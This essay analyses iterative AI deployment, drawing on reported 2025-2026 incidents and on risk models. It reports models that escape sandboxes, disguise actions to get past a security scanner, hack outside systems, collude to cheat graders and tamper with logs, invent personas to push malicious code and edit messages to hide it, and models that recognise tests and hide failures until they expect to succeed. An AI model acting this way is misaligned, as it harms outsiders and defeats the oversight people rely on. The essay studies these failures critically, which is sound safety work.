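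One of Barak's commenters made a similar point by distinguishing the level of capability above which a scheming AI can reliably hide from the level above which AI systems can take over. If the first level is much lower than the second, researchers can study schemers only below the first and have to hope that their methods keep working up to the second. The schemers they catch may also be unusual because they hide badly. Even so, the commenter broadly agreed that researchers will probably be able to study AI systems that hide their intentions. He worried that researchers might be badly rushed, have few distinct models to study, or learn things that don't apply to later models.

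Another reason to expect visible failures is that the AI also gets only one try. A reader of Yudkowsky's 2026 essay asked whether his argument applies equally to an AI attempting its first takeover, and it seems to. No AI has ever taken over the world, so an AI would also have to estimate its chances from weaker evidence. This makes a misjudged attempt more likely, although people would still have to survive it and draw the right conclusion.

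The other reason is that developers keep replacing their models. A model with a 10% chance of success might try anyway if it expects a more capable rival to replace it soon. Obeying was worth zero in the example, but if the model expects to be retired, and retirement is as bad for it as getting caught, it has nothing to lose and should try at any chance of success. Frequent releases ought to reveal hidden aims by giving models a reason to act early.

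A model that wants to take over doesn't have to act before it is replaced if its successor shares its aims, as Bostrom pointed out. Barak considers this far-fetched, because the model would have to care only about taking over and also identify with models that don't exist yet. It is less far-fetched when the steps between models are small, because developers often make a successor by training the previous model further, which may leave its aims in place. The similarity that lets a developer apply evidence from one model to the next could also give the older model a reason to wait.

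Barak is probably right that people will see many failures. They have already seen some, such as those that led OpenAI to pause its long-running model. It is less clear that they will catch the most dangerous kind. Another commenter argued that a developer could correct every instance of scheming it found and still miss a model that had decided not to think about taking over until it could win.

### Problems that nobody notices

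Iteration can also fail without any scheming. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth says people usually expect trial and error to fail because of deception or sudden jumps in capability, but he doesn't think either is among the most reliable ways for it to fail. Engineers improve a design by trying it and fixing what goes wrong, so they can't fix a problem they don't see, whatever the AI's goals are.

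His example of a software executive who paid developers to reduce error messages shows how correction can make this worse. Suppose a model has 100 faults and the developer's tests can detect 80 of them. Training removes 90% of the detectable faults and none of the others, leaving eight detectable faults and 20 hidden ones. The total has fallen by 72%, but the tests show a fall of 90%, and they now detect only 29% of the remaining faults instead of 80%. If the successor inherits those faults, the developer begins the next step with less informative tests.

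Wentworth considers the objection that humanity has survived even though real organisations reward people for hiding problems all the time. He answers that humanity survived because it was hard to wipe out the human species with twentieth-century technology. The objection does show that organisations can often recover from hidden problems once they surface. That supports iterative deployment while failures are small, but not on the critical try.

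People may not know enough to judge whether an AI is right about something they have missed. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder. The lord sees a man running water through a heap of dung and mixing the result with coal and brimstone. One AI adviser tells him that the powder will explode. Another tells him that the ceremony lets the enemy see into his castle from afar. The lord doesn't know enough chemistry to judge between them. He could make some powder himself, but he would be following instructions he doesn't understand from an adviser he has no reason to trust.

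A supporter of small steps could reasonably reply that the lord should start with a pinch. If it flares up, he has learned that it is dangerous, probably without losing his castle. Two advisers who disagree can be useful even if neither is trustworthy, because their disagreement shows him which experiment to run. The method fails when neither adviser mentions an explosion, or when the harm appears only at full scale.

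Some aims are also hard to test at any scale. Wentworth quotes Christiano's example of Bob, this time a voter deciding whether to support a candidate called Alice. An AI can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for her, because anyone can count the votes. But no simple measurement shows whether the AI has helped Bob work out if he should vote for her. A developer could test a long list of precise claims about a successor and find them all true, while the model became steadily better at influencing its users in ways that nobody had listed.

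### Tests that a model can recognise

Developers can look for a treacherous turn early by giving a model what appears to be a real opportunity to escape. For example, they can leave a password where the model will find it, and make sure that the password opens nothing. In the example of the five models, the first has an 80% chance of success and obeys. If a fake opportunity convinces it that its chance is 95%, it will try, and the developer will discover its aim three models early. Testing this way is a stronger reply to Yudkowsky than waiting for a weak system to make a mistake.

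Evaluation awareness can undermine this method, which works only if the model believes the opportunity is real. It can also undermine ordinary tests, even of models far too weak to escape from a server.

A developer could mistake models' growing awareness of being tested for progress. In an invented example, four successive models each misbehave in 1% of the tasks they believe are real and never in those they believe are tests. They differ only in how many tests they recognise.

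| Model | Tests it recognises | Misbehaviour in tests | Misbehaviour in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50% | 1% |
| 2 | 80% | 0.20% | 1% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05% | 1% |
| 4 | 99% | 0.01% | 1% |

The developer would see misbehaviour fall fifty-fold over three small steps, although the models' conduct in real use hadn't changed at all.

Current models can recognise many tests. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 identified nearly 99% of conventional ones from transcripts. If a model could tell tests from real use this well while doing a task, and misbehaved only when it thought the task was real, its rate of misbehaviour would be more than 80 times as high in real use as in tests.

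GPT-5.2 may be nothing like that. The researchers asked it to classify the transcripts, and a model may not do so unprompted in the middle of a task. It may also recognise a test without behaving any differently. A developer can look into this by comparing how a model behaves in tests it recognises with how it behaves in tests it doesn't.

But such a comparison needs enough tests that the model doesn't recognise as tests. If only 1.1% go unrecognised, a developer must run about 136,000 to get the 1,500 it needs to support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.2%. A better approach would be to make the tests more realistic, for instance by building them from real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did in their simulation. However, ordinary conversations contain few opportunities to escape or seize power, and a more valuable opportunity gives the model stronger evidence that it is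 being tested.

This suspicion can also protect people. Suppose the fifth model, with its 96% chance of success, thinks there is a 10% chance that any opportunity it finds is a trap. Its overall chance of success falls to about 86%, below the 90% it needs, so it obeys. A successor with the same skill at escaping might be slightly better at recognising traps and put the chance of a trap at 5%. Its overall chance of success would be about 91%, so it would try to escape.

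## What have step-by-step releases shown about AI safety so far?

Developers have released models in steps for long enough that we can compare the argument with what happened. Four failures from 2025 and 2026 are especially useful for this because the organisations involved published what went wrong. The important questions about each failure are what people expected of the model, what it did, what limited the harm, and whether anyone tried the fix on a later model.

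### A flattering update, April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It praised poor ideas and encouraged users' anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update passed the usual checks. Its test scores looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, so it released the update. OpenAI suspected that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the problem. This was a mild case of what Wentworth had warned about in 2022, that training on human ratings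 rewards a model for mistakes people overlook.

This update was a very small step in capability, yet users noticed the change in behaviour within days. OpenAI could undo it quickly because it ran the model on its own servers, but the update had already reached the general public. OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy and carried the lesson over to a successor, GPT-5. When it released that model in August, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% on questions designed to provoke them.

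### A model that kept trying

The long-running model that OpenAI described in July 2026 was a larger change. OpenAI had built it to work alone for very long periods, and the model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI allowed only limited internal use and monitored what the model did.

In one evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. Its instructions were to post the results only to the company's internal chat, but it instead followed the contest's rules, under which entrants post on a public website. The model was running in a sandbox, a sealed environment meant to prevent outside contact. It spent about an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one, and published its result.

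Another time, the model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions to the problem it was working on, and it tried to access them although they were private. After a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised its actions to get past the scanner. It wrote openly that it was doing this, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning.

Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction and went back to the user, so anyone forecasting "about the same as last time" would have expected the new model to stop too. OpenAI reports that earlier models failed to post publicly only because they gave up before finding a way out. They may already have preferred the contest's rules to the user's, but not been persistent enough to act on that preference. OpenAI had designed its existing tests for shorter tasks, so they missed the problem.

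OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and trained this model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session, because a sequence of actions can be unacceptable even when each action looks acceptable. The monitor can stop the work and alert the user. OpenAI also gave users better tools for inspecting what the model had done.

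To check the monitoring, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

OpenAI followed most of the procedure for iterative deployment, in the right order, but the evidence that the repair worked is weaker. OpenAI gave no figures for how much more the safeguards caught, and the model may not have attempted the same thing when a situation was replayed. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop. It did no damage because it timed out. OpenAI also tested the repair on the same model, in situations it already knew about, so the result is weak evidence of how well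 the safeguards would work on a successor that fails in a new way.

OpenAI also couldn't take back the public posting. It closed the posting quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it, including one from a rival company's model, Claude Opus 4.7. The leak revealed a better way to train a small language model, which hurt nobody, but a similar leak could have revealed something dangerous.

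### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026. Between 7 and 13 July, other tests at the company had gone much further wrong.

OpenAI was testing agents, models that act on their own through software tools, on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. The Decoder reported that the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal solutions. Greenblatt (2026), who investigated with two METR researchers, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every exercise. They then spent days working together to make the scoring system accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents took part. They were supposed to be isolated in separate sandboxes, but they coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

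People had foreseen this kind of event in general terms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk that AI companies' internal agents would start operating without permission, and documented dozens of smaller incidents across the major companies. But a developer can't learn from a general warning which model will do it, when, or that a thousand copies will work together. The sandboxes had also been designed for single agents, and one can infer little about what a group could organise from a failure rate measured on one agent at a time.

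The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Keeping the model inside the company, which is supposed to be the cautious stage of iterative deployment, didn't protect outsiders because the agents could reach the internet. The safeguards OpenAI had rebuilt for its long-running model either didn't cover these tests or didn't stop the agents.

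This failure is also harder to learn from than the earlier one. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and cut off research access, which was sensible for security but prevented the outside investigators from questioning the model or rerunning it under different conditions. They spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on a period that the company had chosen. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on AI systems to analyse it, at a cost METR put at about $400,000. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the incident. In one case, the AI analyst failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious and deceptive. The investigators saw no evidence that it had done so on purpose. Still, a developer that needs AI to analyse evidence about AI has to worry about shared blind spots when investigating incidents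 as well as during testing.

### The UK institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident later the same month. Its researchers were comparing two simulated computer networks used to measure hacking ability. They ran seven models on these networks for a total of 122 runs, with the developers' filters against hacking off and internet access on so that the models could download tools.

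Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. In the worst case, Mythos 5 failed to solve the exercise by permitted means and tried to get in through a piece of open-source software. It submitted malicious code to the project, then invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the change.

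AISI's staff had not expected an incident like this. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that they had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier generations of models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". They also hadn't told the models to leave outsiders alone, because this hadn't seemed necessary for models trained to behave well. A mistake in some runs made the exercise look impossible by legitimate means, but Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs without the mistake.

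The model was not an unusually large step in capability. Seven weeks earlier, METR (2026) had tested it on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" gain. METR couldn't put an upper limit on what the model could do because it had run out of hard enough tasks, but nothing in the results gave reason to expect an abrupt change in behaviour.

The activity started on 25 July, and AISI shut the runs down within an hour of a security alert on 28 July. General network monitoring detected the activity, since nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran. AISI found no resulting harm, but conceded that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant. Some of those people had no connection to the test, such as a member of the public who suspected the code and opened it in a secure environment.

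### Replaying the attack on newer models

AISI then ran the same situation on other companies' models and on Mythos 5's successors, a step missing from the OpenAI cases. It used a simulator with no internet connection. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of experiments.

The first experiment began when Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code. During long tasks, a model's earlier work is condensed into a summary that it reads before continuing. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four of them, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. Yet it still attacked every time with all 16. When the researchers also added a section telling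 it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 trials.

An explicit prohibition therefore made a large difference, though 25 trials are too few to say how large. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

Testing safety claims by questioning a model can miss how it behaves. Mythos 5 could give the right answer when asked whether the attack was acceptable and then carry it out. It also gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was fictional. For instance, it argued that a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant showed the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded finishing the task, but they had little information about the training.

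The second set of experiments used 100 new scenarios. Each included a hacking exercise, the targets the model was allowed to attack, and a summary of failed attempts so far. The researchers measured how often the model then tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
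| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |

If a developer had measured Opus 4.8 and assumed that the rate would at most double in the next model, it would have predicted no more than 16% for Mythos 5. The actual rate was almost three doublings above Opus 4.8's. The last column suggests why. When Opus 4.8 held back, it mostly did so because it expected the attack not to work, and a more capable model finds fewer attacks impractical. GPT-5.5 had a perfect score for the same poor reason, and its successors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, then reached 7% and 32%. Astra's result is hard to interpret,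 however, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

These figures are the closest real match to the imaginary model that obeys until it expects to succeed. However, nothing suggests that these models were waiting for an opportunity or had aims beyond finishing the exercise. A developer who looked only at how often Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 attacked would still have been misled in the same way, because the models' reasons for holding back were more informative than the attack rate.

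Anthropic's later models look much better, and the company thinks improved alignment training may partly explain why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI can't confirm that explanation. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so far more often, so evaluation awareness could account for some or all of the apparent improvement.

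Another reason for caution is that Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 all attacked frequently in replays of the original incident, but almost never in the new scenarios. The replays started with an attack already under way. Whatever kept these models from starting an attack was apparently much less effective at making them abandon one. Only Opus 5.5 refrained from attacking in both the replays and the new scenarios.

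### Low risk because of low ability

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) assesses the risks from the models the company had as of 15 July, including Mythos 5. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic bases part of its case on iterative deployment, claiming that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. The company lists as one limitation that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale", which would make experience with earlier models much less informative.

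In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right about the level of risk, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

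It was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

Some reasons for believing a model is safe can carry over to the next one. If a model is safe because its sandbox is strong, the developer can test the sandbox against the successor. If it is safe because of a training method the developer understands, the developer can use that method again. But if it is safe because it can't do much damage, that reason weakens with each new model, because each step is meant to produce a more capable one. METR's doubt about Anthropic's methods makes this problem worse. Anthropic could repeat its assessment on a successor, get the same reassuring results, and fail to notice that the main reason for believing them no longer applied.

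AISI's incident doesn't contradict the "low" rating, which concerns catastrophes, but it is relevant to the claim about experience. Anthropic didn't discover until August that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real outside system the previous January, so on 15 July its experience with its own earlier models was less complete than it thought.

### What current models can teach

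In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, draws a more hopeful lesson from the same summer. He argues that slowing AI development in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers had no good use for the extra time. The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception, cheating or hacking. He compares studying alignment on them to trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Current models act coherently and also deceive, cheat and hack, all often enough for researchers to study these behaviors, and he calls these models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

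The incidents give his view considerable support. No one could have run AISI's replay on a model from 2023, because no model from that year could have sustained a three-day campaign against a stranger's software project. The replay produced findings that matter for later systems, including the gap between a model's statements about an attack and its actions.

Amodei has an interest in concluding that 2023 was too early to slow down, because Anthropic was building frontier models at the time. His comparison with bacteria also goes a little far, since researchers had worked out before 2023 that training on human approval would reward flattery, and the GPT-4o update showed that this was still true in 2025. But if he is broadly right that people learned little from 2023 models about aligning 2026 models, we may learn little from today's models about systems that are equally far ahead in capability.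 Amodei believes that progress has sped up drastically since the summer, so those systems may be much less than three years away.

His reading of the Hugging Face incident has the same structure as METR's review. The damage was minor, but he thinks a group of agents with similar tendencies and greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over computers across the whole internet.

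### Found early, or not foreseen?

OpenAI considers its experience with the long-running model a success for iterative deployment because it found and addressed the gaps before expanding access. AISI says its purpose is to uncover such behaviour before more capable models are in wide use. A sceptic can answer that nobody predicted any of these failures, and that a method for making the next system safe should have predicted at least one.

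Supporters of iterative deployment have a reasonable case. Tests can't cover everything, and OpenAI would have learned much less if it hadn't released its model. None of the four failures is known to have caused lasting serious harm, and each led to better tests or an investigation that other developers can use.

The evidence that step-by-step releases reveal failures early is weaker than it sounds, because people can only count the failures they have found. The clearest example is the January incident with Opus 4.6. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The search found three cases of unauthorised access but missed this fourth one, because it didn't include that set of records. By the time Anthropic found the case in August, it had moved on to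 several later models, including Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, so it couldn't use the failure to prepare the model that came next. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no further cases as serious, which suggests they are uncommon, but this one had still gone unnoticed for seven months.

The failures were also survivable largely because the models weren't very good at what they attempted. Mythos 5 didn't persuade the maintainer, and OpenAI's agents attracted attention and did little economic damage. More capable models might have succeeded or gone unnoticed for longer. The success of trial and error therefore depends on the same limited ability that METR relied on, and will become harder to repeat as models become more capable.

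The sceptic is closer to the truth on the narrower question of whether these releases have tested safety claims. Nobody in the four cases published a numerical prediction about the new model's behaviour and then checked it. OpenAI came closest with its forecasts for GPT-5.4, but it made them after the model already existed. Developers have mostly limited their releases, watched them closely and fixed problems. This is valuable and has found real faults, but it doesn't show whether developers can predict what the next system will do.

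AISI's scenarios would make such a test possible. Before training its next model, Anthropic could predict that the model will try to deliver malicious code in fewer than 1% of the scenarios, and give a separate figure for replays that begin halfway through an attack. GPT-5.5 would have passed the first test with a score of zero but failed the second.

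## Does the total risk fall when progress is divided into more steps?

A developer who takes smaller steps also has to take more of them. Each step may be safer than one large step while the whole series is just as dangerous. Whether the total risk falls depends on how fast the risk of a step shrinks as the step gets smaller.

Suppose a developer covers a capability distance *D* in *N* equal steps, and each step carries a risk of disaster of *a*(*D*/*N*)ᵏ. The number *a* sets the overall level of danger, and *k* sets how strongly the risk depends on the size of the step. For small risks, the total is about *N* times the risk of one step, or *aDᵏN*¹⁻ᵏ. More steps lower this total only if *k* is greater than 1. In the table, covering the whole distance in one step carries a 10% risk.

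| Number of steps | *k* = 2 | *k* = 1 | *k* = ½ | *k* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 9.6% | 20% | 41% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 27% | 65% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 9.5% | 51% | 99% |

When *k* is 1, dividing progress into smaller steps barely reduces the total risk. When *k* is 0, every step carries the same risk regardless of size, so taking more steps greatly increases the total risk.

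### What decides the exponent

Suppose a step causes harm only if it creates a new fault and the developer's tests miss that fault. If halving the step's size halves both probabilities, the step's risk falls to a quarter, so *k* is 2. This is roughly what supporters of small steps have in mind, since tests designed for one model should suit a close successor better than a distant one.

But the tests might miss the fault just as often after a small step as after a large one, for instance because the model hides it. Halving the steps then only halves the risk from each step, and *k* is 1. A threshold has the same effect if nobody knows where it lies. In the earlier example of five models, escape attempts began once the chance of success passed 90%. Halving the steps makes each one half as likely to cross such a threshold, but there are twice as many steps, so the series still crosses it.

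Other risks come with every release, however small the step. Someone may set up a sandbox wrongly, or leave internet access on because it was harmless last time. If each release adds a fixed 0.1% to the risk in the *k* = 2 column, the total is about 0.1% × *N* + 10%/*N*. Adding steps then lowers the total risk only up to a point. The risk is about 10% for one leap, 2% for ten steps, 5% for fifty steps, and 10% again for a hundred.

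### Going slower

The economics paper *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) has a related exponent, ζ. In one case it covers, the monthly risk from developing new technology is proportional to the speed of development raised to the power ζ. Halving the speed multiplies the monthly risk by (½)^ζ but doubles the number of months development takes. With safety policy held fixed, the total risk halves if ζ is 2, stays the same if ζ is 1, and rises by about 41% if ζ is ½.

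They also consider the danger from existing technology, which builds up for as long as people live with it. Slowing progress increases this danger because it delays any safer technology.

The speed of progress and the size of each step are separate choices. Releasing more often makes each step smaller without slowing progress, but leaves less time to study each model.

Slower progress can reduce total risk if people use the extra time to learn. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates "state hazard", the monthly danger of operating a model, from "step hazard", the danger of moving to a stronger one. Step hazard depends on how much capability rises, not how fast (the *k* = 1 case). Without learning, slower progress leaves step hazard unchanged and adds months of state hazard. In Gan's framework, however, safety research builds up knowledge that lowers both hazards for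 every later model.

Gan works through a scenario based on judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, full-speed development lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of control over AI. Pausing for a year at the start cuts this chance to 40%. The pause adds little danger because the first model is fairly safe, and the year of research cuts all later hazard by 64%.

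The 40% is an input, though. Gan assumed that each month of safety research cuts all later hazard by about 8.3%, chose that figure to reproduce the group's estimate, and points out that nobody has measured the real one. If the research achieved nothing, the pause would only add risk.

### Shared faults and repair

A risk that looks negligible at each step can become large over many steps. If every step has a 1% chance of a serious failure that the developer doesn't detect, the chance of at least one such failure is about 5% over five steps and about 39% over fifty.

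Those figures are correct only if the steps fail independently, but a developer tends to use similar training and tests each time. Suppose there is a one in five chance that its methods have a blind spot that creates a 5% risk of failure at every step, and otherwise there is no risk. The average risk per step is still 1%, but the chance of at least one failure in fifty steps falls to 18% because the failures are concentrated in the cases with a blind spot. A developer with the blind spot should expect two or three failures.

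Correlation also makes a clean record less reassuring. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that wrongly assuming independence can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, although in some cases it makes almost no difference. The paper also finds that a program with no failures sometimes deserves less confidence than one with a few. A plausible reason is that tests that all repeat the same easy check would also produce an unbroken run of successes.

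The total risk is lower if developers can repair faults before they do harm. Suppose an undetected fault does no harm until three more models have come out, and work on each of those models has a 50% chance of exposing it. Only one fault in eight then survives long enough to do harm. The effective risk per step falls from 1% to 0.125%, and the total over fifty steps falls from 39% to about 6%. This requires that the harm is delayed and that people can still fix the fault when they find it, and neither condition holds for a failure on the critical try.

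### When each system checks the next

A chain in which each trusted system helps to check a stronger successor has a best number of steps. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) treat each check as a contest between an overseer and a stronger system that tries to get past it. They use Elo ratings, the chess system in which a player rated 400 points higher is expected to score about 91%. The chain works only if the overseer wins every contest, so its chance of success is the product of the overseer's chances of winning each one.

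Suppose the final system is 1,000 points more capable than the first overseer. Suppose also that catching misbehaviour is much easier than hiding it, so an overseer has an 800-point advantage over a system of equal ability. Their formula then gives these results.

| Steps in the chain | Chance of winning each contest | Chance that the whole chain works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.0% | 24% |
| 2 | 84.9% | 72% |
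| 6 | 97.5% | 86% |
| 20 | 98.7% | 77% |
| 50 | 98.9% | 57% |

The first few divisions greatly reduce the total risk. After that, the overseer wins nearly every contest, and further steps mostly add chances to lose. This overseer would lose about 1% of the time even against a system no more capable than itself, so smaller steps can't reduce the risk per step below about 1%. As the overseer's advantage grows, the best step size approaches about 174 points rather than zero.

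Dividing the distance into more steps doesn't help if the overseer has no advantage over an equally capable system. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best in that case, though in this example it would succeed only 0.3% of the time.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" also fits its formula to four simple games between language models. With a gap of 400 Elo points between the overseer and the system it oversees, and the best number of steps, the chance of success ranged from 9.4% to 51.7%. The highest figure came from a debate game in which a judge who guesses is right half the time. The games are much simpler than real oversight, and the researchers tested only single contests, not whole chains. They acknowledge that in a real chain, errors at one step could compound or weaken at the next.

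We can calculate how much that matters in a simple case. Suppose a sound system has a 1% chance of producing a flawed successor that passes its checks. A flawed system is more likely to pass on its flaw, because it may be unable to detect that flaw in its successor.

| Chance that a flawed system has a flawed successor | Chance that the 50th successor is flawed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 9% |
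| 95% | 16% |
| 100% | 39% |

A test that doesn't rely on the previous system can therefore help a great deal, even if it catches only one inherited flaw in ten, because it moves the risk from the bottom row of the table to the 90% row. Flawed systems will still appear, however, and one of them may cause harm before a sound successor replaces it.

### Comparing each change only with the last

People's standards can also drift over many steps. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the O-rings, rubber seals in the booster rockets. Engineers investigated and made repairs, and the shuttle kept coming back, so NASA came to see the damage as an acceptable risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Vaughan called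 this the "normalization of deviance". Engineers warned about the cold before the last launch but lacked the data to persuade managers.

NASA was using something like trial and error and learning from each flight. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan says that even the worst damage so far had not caused a failure, so managers "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk". Each flight showed that the seals had held under that flight's conditions, but managers treated it as evidence that the design had a safety margin. The UK AI Security Institute made a milder version of this mistake when it kept a judgement about internet access that it had based on weaker models.

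Regulations can allow the same drift. In the United States, many medical devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, called its predicate. The predicate may have qualified in the same way. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) describes how a series of small changes can lead to a device very unlike the one originally tested.

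*Left to Their Own Devices* traces one such series. A test for illegal drugs was the predicate for software that helps diagnose autoimmune disease, and that software was the predicate for a test to find where a cancer had started. All three used a computer program to compare samples with a database.

Surgical meshes, implants that support soft tissue, show how long the chains can get. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) traced the ancestry of 77 meshes that regulators cleared between 2013 and 2015. The median mesh had 33 predicates in its ancestry, over about seven generations. Of the 74 with a recorded ancestry, 12 descended from at least one of three meshes that companies had recalled for flaws in design or materials. Those three had been on the market for three to five years before the recalls, long enough to become predicates for others. Zargar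 and Carr could not tell how many of the descendants had inherited the flaws.

A new combination of familiar parts can also cause problems. Lefkovich and Rothenberg describe a metal hip implant that combined features of several earlier devices. Each feature had a record of safe use, so the implant went on sale without clinical trials. Its maker had to recall it because it shed particles. An AI developer could make the same mistake by joining a well-studied model to well-studied tools and giving it more time to work than any earlier system had.

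If a rule allows each model to be up to 10% worse than the one before, the twentieth successor can be 6.7 times as bad as the first model. Comparing each model with a fixed standard prevents this drift. The EU's Code of Practice partly avoids the problem by normally requiring the model used for comparison to have been fully assessed.

Even a sound comparison supports less than it seems to. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) examines what an assessor may conclude about a new program from the record of an old one. It shows that starting from the assumption that the two are equally reliable is too optimistic once the new program has passed some tests. This is true even though the assumption seems cautious, especially if the new program is certain to be no worse.

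An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the old program is equally likely to fail once in 1,000 uses or once in 10. An assessor who assumes the same of the new program and sees it pass 100 tests can almost rule out the worse rate, and will expect about 1 failure in 1,000 uses. But suppose the improvements would have reduced a failure rate of 1 in 10 to 1 in 100. A program that fails once in 100 uses has a 37% chance of passing all 100 tests, so the assessor should expect about 3.6 failures in 1,000 uses. The estimate was too low because the improvements that made the program safer also made its remaining faults rare enough to escape the tests.

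### The doomed climber

That example raises the possibility that a safety measure could do harm by postponing a failure. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024), the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be kinder to refuse, because the chalk won't stop her from falling and she will fall from higher up.

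They think AI safety may work like the chalk, and their argument has four premises:

- A safety failure will certainly happen. They suggest counting an event as a failure if it directly causes at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the outcome to be.
- Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure.
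- People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, people shouldn't make AI safer. The philosophers present this as a puzzle and challenge anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant to say which premise is false. They sort the possible replies into three groups and find problems with each.

| Reply | What it disputes | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
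| Optimism: safety can improve faster than danger grows | That failure is certain | Safety depends on fallible people, and each advance towards perfection is harder than the last |
| Mitigation: people can limit the damage | That later failures are worse | Damage control depends on the same fallible people, and some harm is permanent |
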